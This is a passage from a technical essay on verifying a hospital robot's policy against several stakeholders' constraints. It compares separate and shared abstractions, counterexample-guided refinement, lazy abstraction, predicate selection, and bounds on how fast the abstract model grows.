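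Ball, Levin and Rajamani attribute the low number to the type of rule. Most of the rules concern the order of calls, so the verifier has to follow the driver's control flow accurately but needs only a few facts about its data. The low number may not carry over to AI policies, because constraints on distances and speeds, such as the patients' constraint, may need many more predicates than a locking rule does.

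SDV's rule set grew from more than 210 rules in version 2.0, released with Windows 7 in 2009, to more than 470 by 2011. Specialists in formal verification wrote only 60 of the 210, while software engineers and interns wrote or revised the others. Separate checks suit this way of working because someone writing a new rule doesn't need to understand anyone else's abstraction.

SDV also raised few false alarms. In the 5,727 checks, SLAM2 reported 512 defects, of which two were false, and it gave no useful result in 187 checks, or 3.3%. On 51 drivers for a newer and simpler interface, it reported 271 defects in 5,202 checks, with no false alarms and only two checks without a useful result. Ball, Levin and Rajamani give lower figures for SDV 2.0: 90% of the defects it reported in the older type of driver were real, and 98% in the newer type. The 2010 test suites included drivers with deliberately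 injected defects, which may account for part of the difference.

Microsoft has since retired the tool. According to the *Static Driver Verifier* page, SDV is not included in the driver kit for Windows 24H2, although developers can still run it from an older kit. Microsoft now requires results from CodeQL, which searches code with queries that developers write, and accepts SDV only for older products. The *SDV Deprecation Announcement* gives practical reasons: CodeQL has a dedicated team, works on more kinds of driver project and makes new checks easier to write. It also says that CodeQL doesn't yet offer everything SDV did and cannot read SDV's rules directly. The announcement doesn't mention any problem with checking one rule at a time, but it suggests that a large library of rules and models takes a lot of work to maintain.

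### Repeated work, audits and the concrete model

Separate checks repeat work, because each one explores the same system again. In one run that Ball, Levin and Rajamani report, checking 100 drivers against 80 rules required 8,000 checks and took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine. That is an average of one check every 13.5 seconds, and because the checks are independent, more machines would shorten the run. Many checks also need very little work. In the 2010 test, SDV passed 2,477 of the 5,727 checks before it built any abstraction, because the driver contained no chain of calls that could lead to the rule's error state.

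Separate checks also limit the damage when one fails. The 187 checks without a useful result didn't affect the others, whereas if a shared model runs out of memory, no party gets a proof. When the policy changes, the verifier has to repeat only the checks whose cones include the change. For example, it has to redo the patients' proof for a new braking threshold but not for a new drawer rule.

Even so, sharing one model can take less time overall if there are enough constraints. In the coin-tossing protocol with five processes, the shared model, which kept all the labels, took 2.88 seconds to build and 0.12 seconds to check, while merging and checking for a single formula took 0.51 seconds. If other formulas took about as long, the shared model would become faster overall at the eighth. With six processes, the shared model took too long to build for sharing to help. Experiments on Linux drivers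 test the same trade-off on real software.

Separate abstractions are harder to defend when it comes to auditing, because every check adds another one to audit. *The Static Driver Verifier Research Platform*, by Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, describes a release of about 2,800 Boolean programs from SDV runs, each between 1 and 31 megabytes, which is too much for anyone to read. Someone still needs to check them, because verifiers make mistakes. The first version of SLAM sometimes ruled out steps that a driver could take, so it could pass a driver without having proved anything. Ball and colleagues call this "false verification" and discovered it by comparing the old engine with the new one, SLAM2. In 64 checks the old engine reported a pass and SLAM2 ran out of time or memory. They had strong evidence that the old passes were unsound, but thought it unrealistic to investigate every case.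 They also compared SLAM2 with another engine, YOGI, and found eight checks that YOGI had passed but in which SLAM2 found real defects.

Auditors can check the proof instead of the abstraction. To check the patients' proof, an auditor only has to confirm that the inequality v ≤ max(1, d − 1) holds at the start, excludes the forbidden states and still holds after every step. There are 50 combinations of distance and speed, with at most three steps from each, so a short program can do this and the auditor doesn't have to trust the verifier. The pharmacy's auditor can ignore the patients' proof. A regulator responsible for the whole robot has to check every proof, and also that they all concern the same policy and world model. If each certificate included a cryptographic hash of both, the regulator could confirm that they match by comparing the hashes.

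Every proof still depends on the concrete world model. If that model is wrong about how people move, all the certificates can be wrong together, and using separate abstractions will not reveal the mistake. In SDV, the model of Windows mattered at least as much as the engine. For the newer type of driver, SDV 1.6 reported 300 defects, 75 of them false. SDV 2.0 reported 271, none of them false, with either the old engine or the new one. Ball and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better rules and a better model of Windows. Getting these right took years, partly because Microsoft's own kernel experts often disagreed about subtle points in the rules, as Ball and colleagues found in 2006.

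A shared abstraction depends on the concrete model just as heavily, so this is no reason to prefer one. But a shared abstraction does ensure that all the parties use the same concrete model. Separate checks can end up using different ones, and in SDV they did to some extent. SDV assigns each rule one of two harnesses, pieces of code that imitate the operating system calling the driver. One harness calls any single routine, starting from an arbitrary state. The other loads the driver, starts the device, calls one routine, then removes the device and unloads the driver. If a driver passes one rule under the first harness and another rule under the second, the two results together cover only the situations that both harnesses allow. SDV had a good reason to include the second harness, which produced fewer false alarms on rules that depend on what happened when the driver started. Hospital departments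 might have equally good reasons to adjust the world model for their own constraints, and each adjustment would add an assumption to the joint guarantee.

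## The case for starting coarse and refining where a proof fails

A verifier can also start with almost no distinctions, rather than with everyone's terms or one party's at a time, and add a distinction only when a proof fails for lack of it. The combined vocabulary is then an upper limit on how many of the parties' terms the verifier will track, and a proof may need far fewer. For example, if the hospital's robot had a top speed of 2, the single predicate v ≥ 3 would be enough to prove the patients' constraint. The model would have a slow cell and a fast cell with no step from slow to fast, so the proof would not require tracking anyone's position.

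A proof sometimes needs distinctions that the stakeholder it concerns never mentions, as the patients' proof does. The verifier then has to work out those distinctions, and false alarms are the best clue to what they are.

### The refinement loop

The standard procedure is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues presented in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). The verifier builds a coarse abstract model and checks the constraint on it. If the model contains no violation, the constraint holds. If it does, the verifier tests whether the concrete system can follow the same path. It starts with the initial states in the path's first cell, finds which states in the next cell they can step to, and repeats this for each cell along the path. If any concrete state remains at the end, the violation is real. Otherwise the violation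 is spurious, and the verifier splits the last cell that the system could reach and checks the refined model.

In one of their examples, twelve numbered states are grouped into four cells of three, and the abstract model has a path through all four cells. The real system can get as far as state 9 in the third cell, but state 9 has no step into the fourth. The abstract path exists only because state 7, an unreachable state in the same cell as 9, does have such a step. The refinement must put 7 and 9 in different cells. State 8 is unreachable and has no step into the fourth cell, so it can go with either.

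Kurshan's localization reduction already used counterexamples in this way to choose which freed variables to restore. When the verifier splits cells instead, each split adds at least one cell. Every cell holds at least one state, so on a finite model the loop must end with either a proof or a real violation. For the robot, the loop could never produce more than 1,000 cells.

### Repairing the patients' proof

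The patients' two predicates, near (d ≤ 2) and fast (v ≥ 3), divided the states into four cells. The resulting model produced a false alarm, a path from far-and-slow to far-and-fast to near-and-fast.

The verifier can find the fault by working backwards from the violation. Suppose the robot ends the last step at v ≥ 3 with a person at d ≤ 2. People move at most 1 metre per step, and at this distance the policy reduces speed by one unit, so before the step the robot must have had d ≤ 3 and v ≥ 4. Verification researchers call this a weakest precondition, the least that must be true before a step for the violation to be possible after it. The only state in far-and-fast that meets it is d = 3 and v = 4. One step earlier, the person would have been within 4 metres, where the policy brakes, so the robot would have needed a speed of 5. It cannot go that fast, so the path is spurious.

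The conditions d ≤ 3 and v ≥ 4 produced the contradiction, so the verifier adds them as predicates. Distance now has three bands (0–2, 3 and 4–9 metres) and so does speed (0–2, 3 and 4), which makes nine cells. The search reaches six of them. It does not reach the two that the patients forbid or the one with d = 3 and v = 4, so the proof succeeds. The extra thresholds in the earlier nine-cell proof came from two other parties, whereas these come from the patients' constraint and the robot's own behaviour.

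The shared model of 36 cells needs the same repair, because it still groups the state d = 3, v = 4 with states that the robot can reach. Adding d ≤ 3 and v ≥ 4 gives distance and speed four bands each, for a total of 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 cells. Fixing a gap in the patients' proof has therefore added 28 cells to a model that the pharmacy and the facilities department also use. With separate abstractions, the patients' model grows by five cells and the others do not change.

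Much of this growth comes from applying each new predicate to every cell. If the verifier splits only the cell that made the proof fail, by separating the state d = 3, v = 4 from the rest of far-and-fast, the patients' proof needs five cells. The shared model has four copies of that cell, one for each combination of battery and drawer, and splitting all four gives 40 cells instead of 64.

### Choosing where to split

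A false alarm usually allows many splits, and the coarsest one keeps the model smallest. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest split is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it quickly in every case. The difficulty comes from states like number 8 in their example, which can go on either side. When a model has several groups of variables, each cut divides the values of one group throughout the model, so the placement of these free states affects how many cuts the verifier needs. If there are no free states, a fast algorithm finds the coarsest split. In their 2003 article, Clarke and colleagues add that even a good approximation is probably hard to find. They sketch an argument that a method for finding one would also closely approximate the smallest number of colours needed to colour a graph, which is known to be hard.

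As a shortcut, their tool groups all the free states with those that could continue the false path, then runs the fast algorithm. For the robot, this does worse than working backwards. Suppose the checker reports a path on which the robot spends three states in far-and-slow while it picks up speed, then moves to far-and-fast and near-and-fast. The real robot can follow this path only as far as four of the 14 states in far-and-fast, those with v = 3 and a person 6 to 9 metres away. One other state, d = 3 with v = 4, could continue to the violation, and the remaining nine are free.

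The shortcut therefore splits the distance range between 5 and 6 metres and the speed range between 3 and 4. This again gives nine cells, but the proof fails. A robot at speed 4 can move from 6 metres to 5, which puts it in a cell that also contains a distance of 3 metres. On the next false path, the shortcut splits the distance range between 4 and 5 metres, and the proof succeeds with 12 cells.

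Finding the best repair for a single false alarm is NP-hard, and even a series of best repairs may not lead to the smallest model, because refinement only splits cells. For example, the predicate v ≤ max(1, d − 1) proves the patients' constraint with two cells, but a verifier that starts from the patients' four cells cannot reduce them to two.

The shortcut still performed well on real hardware designs. Clarke and colleagues compared their tool with a standard model checker that used cone-of-influence reduction. Three of the designs below came from industry.

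| Design | Variables | Dropped by cone of influence | Abstracted at the start by the new tool | Time with cone of influence | Time with the new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI bus | 50 | 4 | 12–13 | 2,343 s | 546 s |
| Industrial 1 | 72 | 0 | 50 | 99 s | 9 s |
| Industrial 2 | 101 | 0 | 84 | 486 s | 33 s |
| Industrial 3 | 190 | 0 | 173 | 617 s | 15 s |

In the industrial designs, every variable could affect the property, so cone-of-influence reduction removed nothing, even though most of the detail was irrelevant to the proof. On two smaller designs, the times were nearly the same.

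The main test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor, described in about 61,500 lines of code. Two existing model checkers failed on it, including the one with cone-of-influence reduction. The new tool abstracted 144 of about 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a bug that nobody had noticed. However, people had already done much of the simplifying. They left out three of the processor's operational units, which reduced the design to about 4,000 registers, and Fujitsu's engineers then cut it to about 500 by removing the data path by hand. The experiment shows that refinement can succeed where other tools fail, but not that it can replace the modeller's judgement about what to include.

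### Different precision in different places

The five-cell proof worked because the verifier drew the extra distinction in one cell only. *Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002) applies the same idea to programs. Its verifier builds a tree of the abstract states it can reach, and each node has its own precision, which is the set of predicates tracked there. When the search runs into an error, the verifier works backwards along the path until it finds the point from which the error is impossible. It adds new predicates from that point onwards and keeps the rest of the tree.

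One example is a small program that must never acquire a lock twice in a row or release one it doesn't hold. The program starts by choosing between two branches. The proof depends on whether the variables "new" and "old" are equal on one branch, and on whether a counter called "got_lock" is zero on the other. The verifier tracks each fact only on the branch where it matters. A conventional loop would track both facts everywhere and rebuild the whole model after each refinement.

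Henzinger and colleagues tested their tool, BLAST, on six programs, most of them device drivers. For a simplified serial driver of 370 lines, the proof used 28 predicates in total, but at most 18 at any one point. This lowers the limit on combinations of truth values at a single point from about 268 million to 262,144. The method suits this driver because the property being checked has two separate branches that need different predicates. On three of the six programs, the verifier needed all its predicates at the same point, so there was no such saving, but those proofs used at most five predicates.

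Chaki, Clarke and colleagues found a wider gap in *Predicate Abstraction with Minimum Predicates* when they ran BLAST on 26 benchmarks, most of them from the OpenSSL software for encrypted connections. BLAST used 45 predicates per benchmark on average, of which at most nine were active at any one point.

For the hospital, a place in the program could correspond to a stage of the robot's round. If the world model recorded where the robot was, the verifier might track the drawer only on the wards and the battery only on the way back to the charger. The whole proof could then use every party's terms without needing all of them at any one stage. The saving depends on how much the parties' concerns overlap. The patients and the pharmacy both care about people close to the robot, so the verifier would have to track both parties' terms wherever people walk.

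### Predicates that are no longer needed

Refinement usually adds predicates and never removes them, even when a later one makes an earlier one unnecessary. In an example from Chaki and colleagues, either of two predicates, p1 or p2, would remove the first false path, and the verifier happens to pick p1. Only p2 removes the next false path, so the verifier ends up tracking both, although p2 alone would have been enough. *Making Predicate Abstraction Efficient* (2003) also notes that existing ways of choosing predicates may keep redundant ones. In a shared model, these redundant predicates would add to the verification work for every party.

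Chaki and colleagues' tool keeps a list of all the false paths found so far. After each new one, it chooses a fresh set of predicates from the conditions at the program's branches. For each path on the list, it tries combinations of these conditions, smallest first, and records which ones remove the path. From the recorded combinations, an optimisation solver then selects the fewest predicates that remove every path. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so the tool considered only the first 1,000 combinations for each path.

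They compared this with two alternatives in the same tool, MAGIC. One keeps every predicate, and the other greedily tries to drop predicates one at a time in random order. The table gives averages over the 26 benchmarks, each with a three-hour limit. The memory figures cover only the larger benchmarks.

| Method | Time | Rounds of refinement | Branch conditions in the final set | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
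| Keep every predicate | 1,804 s | 12 | 22 | 235 MB |
| Drop predicates greedily | 6,276 s | 68 | 5 | 104 MB |
| Choose the smallest set | 207 s | 14 | 3 | 42 MB |

A short list of predicates does not guarantee a fast proof. The greedy method kept few predicates but needed so many rounds that it ran out of time on half the benchmarks. On several benchmarks, choosing the smallest set took longer than keeping everything, in one case nearly three times as long. Searching more thoroughly for small sets did not help either. On one server benchmark, raising the limit from 100 combinations to 6,400 increased the time from 262 seconds to 26,203, and the final set still had two predicates.

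The OpenSSL routines have only about 350 lines each, and all the properties tested were true. But the difference between 22 conditions and three suggests that much of what a refinement loop accumulates results from the order in which it encounters false alarms. If a hospital's model grows with every new constraint, the hospital should check whether the model still needs the old predicates before concluding that the parties' demands are too complex.

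### Explanations that fit only one path

Refinement also depends on how the verifier proves that a false path is impossible. Many tools get their predicates from Craig interpolation. As Rümmer explains, the verifier derives a chain of statements from the proof. The first is true of every initial state, each later one is true after one more step, and the last contradicts the violation. These statements become the new predicates.

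A single path can have several such explanations. The patients' false path has two steps, and the robot starts at speed 0. One correct explanation is that its speed is at most 0 at the start, at most 1 after one step and at most 2 after two, so it can't yet be going fast. This adds v ≤ 0 and v ≤ 1 to the patients' predicates and gives eight cells, but it rules out only violations that take exactly two steps. The abstract robot can still pass through speeds 0, 1 and 2, reach far-and-fast one step later, and make the same impossible jump to near-and-fast. Working backwards gave an explanation based on the brakes, so it holds for paths of every length.

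Poor explanations can keep the loop running forever on an infinite model. Suppose the pharmacy's robot keeps one count of the doses in its drawer and another of the doses in its log. Both counts start at zero, go up by one when the robot loads a dose, and go down by one when it delivers a dose. The robot loads any number of doses and then delivers them all. The pharmacy requires that the log never show a dose when the drawer is empty.

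A false path with one dose leads the verifier to add the predicates "drawer = 1" and "log = 1". The next false path has two doses and leads it to add "drawer = 2" and "log = 2". The abstract model still cannot distinguish between numbers larger than those already added, so it always has another false path with more doses. The single predicate "drawer = log" would rule out all these false paths.

In *Path Invariants*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2006) see this as an inherent limitation of methods that refine the abstraction to remove one impossible path. They propose treating the impossible path, including any loops it passes through, as a small program. In the pharmacy's case, that program would load and deliver any number of doses. An explanation that covers all its runs has to relate the number of doses loaded to the number delivered, because no fixed list of numbers can cover every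 run.

The order in which the verifier tries predicates can also help. *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms* (2025) sorts all possible predicates into levels and shows that CEGAR always terminates when a proof exists, provided that the verifier takes each new predicate from the lowest level that will work. If the levels depended on the length of the formula and the size of its numbers, "drawer = log" would be on a low level and "drawer = 1,000" on a much higher one. The verifier would run out of small numbers and have to try "drawer = log" before it reached 1,000.

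No ordering helps if no suitable proof exists. Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether some finite set of predicates is enough to prove a given property. They also found that lazy abstraction can loop forever on a program that has an easy proof. To save work, the verifier may keep the part of the tree beyond the point where it refines. In their example, an old node there still lacks the new predicate, so searching from it recreates the same false alarm each time. Discarding that part of the tree and searching it again solves the problem but repeats work.

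*Lazy Shape Analysis* (Beyer, Henzinger and Théoduloz, 2006) points out a simpler way refinement can fail, in which the verifier recognises a false alarm but finds no suitable predicate to remove it. All these failures look the same to the parties, who get neither a certificate nor a real violation. The guarantee that refinement terminates on finite models helps little here, because a realistic hospital model could have far more states than a computer can store, and the loop might need to separate a large share of them.

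A new predicate isn't always the right response to a false alarm. In the shared model, testing predicates separately raised an alarm even though the model already had every distinction it needed. *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (Yavuz, 2017) deals with a similar problem in systems with unbounded whole numbers. Its verifier uses predicates for some variables and keeps the exact values of the rest. To stop the search from running forever, it also uses widening, which replaces a growing set of states with a larger set that no longer grows. Either the predicates or the widening can cause a false alarm, so the method first works out which one did, then adds predicates or delays the widening accordingly. Without this test, a verifier could keep enlarging the shared model to correct an error that the stakeholders' terms didn't cause.

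### Predicates from a language model

A language model can suggest a predicate from the program's text, without a false path to learn from. *Quokka* (2025) asks a language model for an invariant, a statement that should be true every time the program reaches a certain point, typically the start of a loop. An ordinary verifier then checks whether the invariant holds and whether the required property holds assuming the invariant. If both checks succeed, the property is proved. If the property fails even under the assumption, it also fails without it, because an assumption can only remove behaviours. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

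For the robot, a language model might suggest v ≤ d, meaning that the speed never exceeds the distance to the nearest person. This would be enough to prove the patients' constraint, but it isn't true. The policy keeps the robot moving at speed 1 even when a person walks right up to it, so v can be 1 when d = 0. The verifier would therefore reject the suggestion on the first question. The suggestion v ≤ 4 would pass that question but leave the patients' proof as hard as before. The suggestion v ≤ max(1, d − 1) passes both questions and gives the two-cell proof without any refinement.

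A bad suggestion therefore wastes time but can't lead to a false certificate, as long as the verifier is sound. The parties don't have to trust the language model, or even know that the verifier used one. But soundness doesn't ensure that the suggestions are useful. A language model can keep suggesting true statements that don't help, whereas a refinement loop removes at least one false path each time it finds a suitable predicate.

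## How fast the shared model grows as parties are added

Separate abstractions and refinement both avoid building one model from every party's predicates. How much this saves depends on the size of that model, which the number of predicates alone doesn't determine. For ten parties with 30 predicates in total, the model could need 31 cells or more than a billion.

### The worst case

Predicates are logically independent if every combination of their truth values describes at least one state. A party with k independent predicates divides the states into 2ᵏ cells, because each predicate doubles the number of cells. As Rümmer notes, a verifier can store each cell as a string of k bits, one per predicate. If m parties have k predicates each and all km predicates are independent, the common refinement has 2ᵏᵐ cells, while separate abstractions have m × 2ᵏ in total. Each new party therefore multiplies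 the number of cells in the shared model by 2ᵏ but adds only 2ᵏ cells to the total for separate abstractions.

With ten parties and three predicates each, the shared model has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 cells, and the ten separate models have 80 in total. At 30 bits per cell, the shared list takes up about 4 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold. The steps between cells are a bigger problem. Any cell might have a step to any cell, including itself, so the number of candidate steps is the square of the number of cells. The shared model has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ candidate steps, and a verifier testing a million per second would need more than 36,000 years to check them all. The separate models have 640 candidate steps in total.

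The hospital's shared model is well below the worst-case size. The three parties' six predicates have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of truth values, but only 36 describe a possible state of the robot. Anyone within 2 metres is also within 4, and a robot with a speed of at least 3 also has a speed of at least 1, so the two distance predicates allow three combinations instead of four, as do the two speed predicates. The shared model therefore has 36 cells and 36² = 1,296 candidate steps, while the separate abstractions have 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 cells and 3 × 4² = 48 candidate steps in total.

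These figures include only the predicates in the parties' constraints. In either approach, any predicates that refinement adds for a proof are additional.

### Predicates about the same quantity

Thresholds on one quantity always overlap like this. Twenty thresholds on distance give 21 bands, because each new threshold splits only one band. When the thresholds concern several quantities, the numbers of bands multiply. The table shows the effect for 30 different thresholds.

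| Distribution of the 30 thresholds | Cells |
|---|---|
| All on one quantity | 31 |
| Ten on each of three quantities | 1,331 |
| Six on each of five quantities | 16,807 |
| Three on each of ten quantities | 1,048,576 |
| One on each of 30 quantities | 1,073,741,824 |

How much a new party enlarges the shared model therefore depends mostly on whether it introduces a new quantity. In the robot's 36-cell model, each new threshold on distance adds 12 cells, one for each combination of speed band, battery band and drawer position. A yes-or-no fact about something new, such as whether the floor is wet, doubles the 36 cells to 72. If each of ten parties introduces its own quantity with three thresholds, the shared model has the million cells shown in the fourth row, while the separate models have four cells each.

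Similar savings occur in engineering models. In *Predicate Abstraction for Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, Alur, Dang and Ivančić study systems that combine continuous quantities with discrete modes, such as a heater that is on or off. Their thermostat example has five thresholds on a clock and five on the temperature, which give 6 × 6 = 36 cells out of 1,024 combinations of truth values. A model of vehicles that coordinate their movements has 17 predicates and 785 cells, out of 131,072 combinations. Alur and colleagues explain that there are so few cells because many predicates have boundaries that are parallel or don't cross in the part of the state space that matters.

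A predicate can also combine quantities, as v + d ≤ 6 does. If the quantities are real numbers, a linear inequality like this describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In two dimensions the boundary is a line. When the verifier adds the nth line, the earlier lines cross it in at most n − 1 points and cut it into at most n pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so the nth line adds at most n regions. The plane starts as one region, so 20 lines give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions.

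The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Stanley (2006), in *An Introduction to Hyperplane Arrangements*, proves that a new boundary adds exactly as many regions as the old boundaries cut it into, which is a counting problem with one dimension fewer. Repeating this step gives the general limit. With n half-spaces in D dimensions, the number of cells is at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,D),

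where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The arrangement reaches this limit when the boundaries are in general position, which in two dimensions means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. For 20 predicates, the limit is 21 cells in one dimension, 211 in two and 1,351 in three, compared with 1,048,576 combinations of truth values.

If the number of quantities, D, stays fixed, the limit grows roughly as the Dth power of the number of predicates, n. With three quantities, doubling n multiplies the limit by about eight. But new parties often add quantities too. For 20 predicates on ten quantities, the limit is 616,666, more than half the worst case, and on 20 quantities it equals the worst case.

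### Curved boundaries and other predicates

Many safety rules have curved boundaries. A department might forbid the robot to go within 5 metres of an oxygen store, and the boundary of that zone is a circle on the floor plan. A new circle crosses each earlier one in at most two points, so 20 circles divide the floor into at most 382 regions.

For polynomial inequalities in general, the classical limit comes from a theorem that Hugh Warren proved in 1968. In the version in *Coin Flipping in Dynamic Programming is Almost Useless* (2020), n polynomials of degree at most g in D variables produce at most (8eng/D)ᴰ patterns of positive, negative and zero values, where e is the constant 2.718… and n is at least D. The number of predicates again matters much less than the number of variables, which is the exponent. *Ordering Candidates via Vantage Points* (2023) gives a sharper limit for patterns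 without zeros. These patterns are enough for counting cells, because a tiny shift of each boundary removes the zeros without merging any cells. For 20 circles, the sharper limit is 25,632, which is well below a million but far above 382. Warren's theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the number of cells grows than for estimating the number itself.

Some predicates, such as "the patient has signed a consent form", have no useful geometry. The Sauer–Shelah lemma still limits the number of cells if only a few predicates can be independent at once. Two states share a cell exactly when the same predicates are true in both, so the number of cells is the number of different sets of true predicates. If no group of more than s predicates is logically independent, then n predicates produce at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,s) cells, by the lemma as stated in *On the Column Number of Delta-Modular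 Matrices* (2026).

The number s is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the collection of lists. *The extremal number of Venn diagrams* (2019) defines it in terms of the predicates, as the size of the largest group of them whose Venn diagram has no empty region. The formula matches the one for half-spaces because at most D half-spaces in D dimensions can be independent.

The robot's largest independent group has four predicates, one each for distance, speed, battery and drawer. The lemma's upper limit is therefore 57 cells, which is closer to the 64 combinations than to the true count of 36. The limit is more informative when there are many predicates and few are independent. For 30 predicates of which at most five are independent, it is 174,437 cells instead of a billion.

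The lemma also implies that the worst-case count either equals 2ⁿ for every n or grows no faster than a polynomial, as *A Guide to NIP theories* (2012) explains. For example, growth stays polynomial however many parties join if each may choose any circles on one floor plan, but it is exponential if each may name a new yes-or-no fact. An independent group can include predicates from every party, so s can rise with each new party, and then the polynomial limit no longer helps.

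### Overlap, unreachable cells and compact storage

Predicates produce fewer cells when one implies or excludes another. If 20 predicates each place the robot in a different room, at most one is true at a time, so they give at most 21 cells. The verifier can find which combinations are possible without testing them all. Alur and colleagues split the state space by one predicate at a time and store the pieces in a tree. When a piece is empty, they skip all the combinations below it. No level of the tree has more non-empty pieces than the final number of cells, so the vehicle model, with 17 predicates and 785 cells, needs at most 2 × 17 × 785 = 26,690 tests for emptiness, compared with 131,072 for testing every combination.

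Predicates with similar meanings can still enlarge the model as much as unrelated ones. Suppose ten departments each have their own detector for whether someone is near the robot. If the detectors always agreed, the ten predicates would give two cells. But if the world model lets any detector fail at any time, all 1,024 combinations are possible, and an abstraction for a "never" constraint has to include every one of them, even if disagreements are extremely rare.

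The verifier's search also skips cells it cannot reach, which left Graf and Saidi with only 475 of more than half a million combinations. Skipping helps less with the hospital's robot, where the search reaches 28 of the 36 cells if the battery and drawer can take any value at any time. The other eight have a stationary robot with a person within 4 metres, which can't happen because the policy never stops the robot once it has started. Four of the 28 are false alarms, in which the robot is moving fast and a person is within 2 metres.

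Counting only reachable cells helps most when the system's rules link its quantities. The robot's policy links speed to distance but does not control where people walk. A world model that errs on the side of allowing too much, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, leaves more cells reachable. If a new party's quantity can change freely whatever the robot does, each of its values can occur with every cell already reachable.

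Instead of listing cells one by one, a verifier can also store a set of them as a graph called a binary decision diagram. Each node tests whether one predicate is true, and the result determines which node comes next. The last node, "yes" or "no", shows whether the cell belongs to the set. Identical parts of the graph appear only once. The set of all 2³⁰ cells, for instance, needs only the single node "yes".

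The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of its questions. Suppose two departments keep separate records of the same ten yes-or-no facts, and the world model guarantees that the records agree. If the questions about each fact are placed together, one for each department, the diagram needs 32 nodes. If all of one department's questions come first, it needs 3,071, because it must have a separate branch for each of that department's 1,024 possible sets of answers before the other department's questions begin. With 20 facts, the figures are 62 and 3,145,727. A verifier for many stakeholders should therefore order the predicates by subject rather than by party.

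For some sets, the diagram grows exponentially in every order. One example is the set of pairs of binary numbers whose product has a 1 as its middle digit. Compact storage also does little to reduce the work of computing the steps between cells, which took Graf and Saidi far more resources than storing the result.

Cartesian abstraction saves space by storing less information. *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025) explains that each of its abstract states is a list of predicates joined by "and". A list that fixes two of 30 independent predicates therefore covers 2²⁸ cells, or about 268 million. The abstraction loses the links between predicates, which is why the patients' proof failed earlier.

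### When the vocabulary understates the cost

The limits so far apply to the cells that the parties' predicates define. If the parties need the shared model to answer every question they might ask about what can happen, its partition must also be stable: if one state in a cell can move to a given cell in one step, every state in that cell can too. Making the partition stable requires splitting cells according to the system's behaviour, which can divide the states much more finely than the parties' predicates do.

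Suppose the pharmacy's drawer rule is in force and the battery loses one unit at every step until it is empty. The three parties' vocabulary still gives 36 cells, but the coarsest stable partition has 720, for a robot with 1,000 concrete states. Distance and speed account for the 40 cells found earlier, and the drawer doubles that number. The battery then multiplies it by nine, because each level from 2 upwards takes a different number of steps to reach the facilities department's threshold, b ≤ 1.

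Stable partitions for the separate constraints are much smaller. The patients' partition needs 34 cells, and the pharmacy's needs 20, one for each combination of distance and drawer position. The facilities department's needs 18. Its speed predicate depends only on whether the robot is moving, which it always is after the first step, so distance has no effect on the predicate. The three partitions total 72 cells, a tenth of the number in the shared model.

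On an infinite model, a single predicate can make the splitting endless. Suppose the drawer can hold any number of doses, the robot delivers one per step, and the only predicate is "the drawer is empty". A drawer with five doses empties in five steps and one with six empties in six, so no two numbers of doses can share a cell. Aydin Gol, Ding and colleagues (2012), in *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems*, note that finite stable partitions exist only for certain classes of systems, and that the usual splitting algorithm in general never finishes.

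Their own method finds one for systems that switch between several linear rules of motion and always move towards a resting point. It divides the space into nested layers, using a function whose value decreases at every step, and leaves out a region around the resting point. The splitting ends because the system can spend only a limited time in the layers. A system made up of a robot and people who can walk back and forth need not settle towards a resting point.

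For finite models, the time needed depends more on the concrete system than on the vocabulary. The Paige–Tarjan algorithm takes time at most proportional to t log n for a system with n states and t steps between them. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (Groote, Martens and de Vink, 2022) proves that no algorithm based on repeated splitting can improve on this order of growth in the worst case. The parties' predicates only determine the starting partition. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) proposes learning a suitable partition from sample steps instead of processing the entire state space, but this can't succeed when no finite partition of the required kind exists.

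Greater accuracy also requires a larger model. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, treat an abstraction as a lossy code that replaces each exact starting state with the name of its cell. They measure how far the abstract paths from that cell can stray from the real path, averaged over starting states. For a fixed accuracy and number of steps, the minimum number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to their formula, halving the permitted distance multiplies this minimum by 2ᴰ in D dimensions, which is 8 for three dimensions and 1,024 for ten. Systems with more complex behaviour need even more cells.

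The theorem covers systems whose present state fully determines the next one, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot among unpredictable people. It also concerns accuracy about the whole state, which a proof of one constraint may not need. The patients' two-cell proof, for example, uses almost no information about where the robot is. But parties should expect growth of this kind if they want a shared model to predict all their quantities accurately, not just to determine whether the constraints they have written down hold.

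### Replacing similar predicates with one stricter predicate

The parties can also shrink the vocabulary by agreeing on common terms. The patients' rule refers to people within 2 metres, and the pharmacy's refers to people within 4. If the patients adopted the pharmacy's threshold, their rule would forbid speeds of 3 or more whenever someone is within 4 metres. This would remove one distance band and shrink the model from 36 cells to 24.

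This replacement is sound because the new rule forbids everything the old one did. However, the robot breaks the new rule. It can be moving at speed 4 with a person 5 metres away, then at speed 3 one step later with the person 4 metres away. The violation is real, so no refinement can remove it, even though the robot has always obeyed the rule the patients wanted. The table shows the results of other choices.

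| Patients' rule forbids | Cells in the shared model | Does the robot obey? |
|---|---|---|
| v ≥ 3 while d ≤ 2 (original) | 36 | Yes |
| v ≥ 3 while d ≤ 4 | 24 | No, it can do 3 at 4 metres |
| v ≥ 1 while d ≤ 2 | 24 | No, it can do 1 at 2 metres |
| v ≥ 1 while d ≤ 4 | 16 | No, it can do 3 at 4 metres |

The third and fourth rows borrow the facilities department's threshold for speed, which would require the robot to stop whenever somebody came near.

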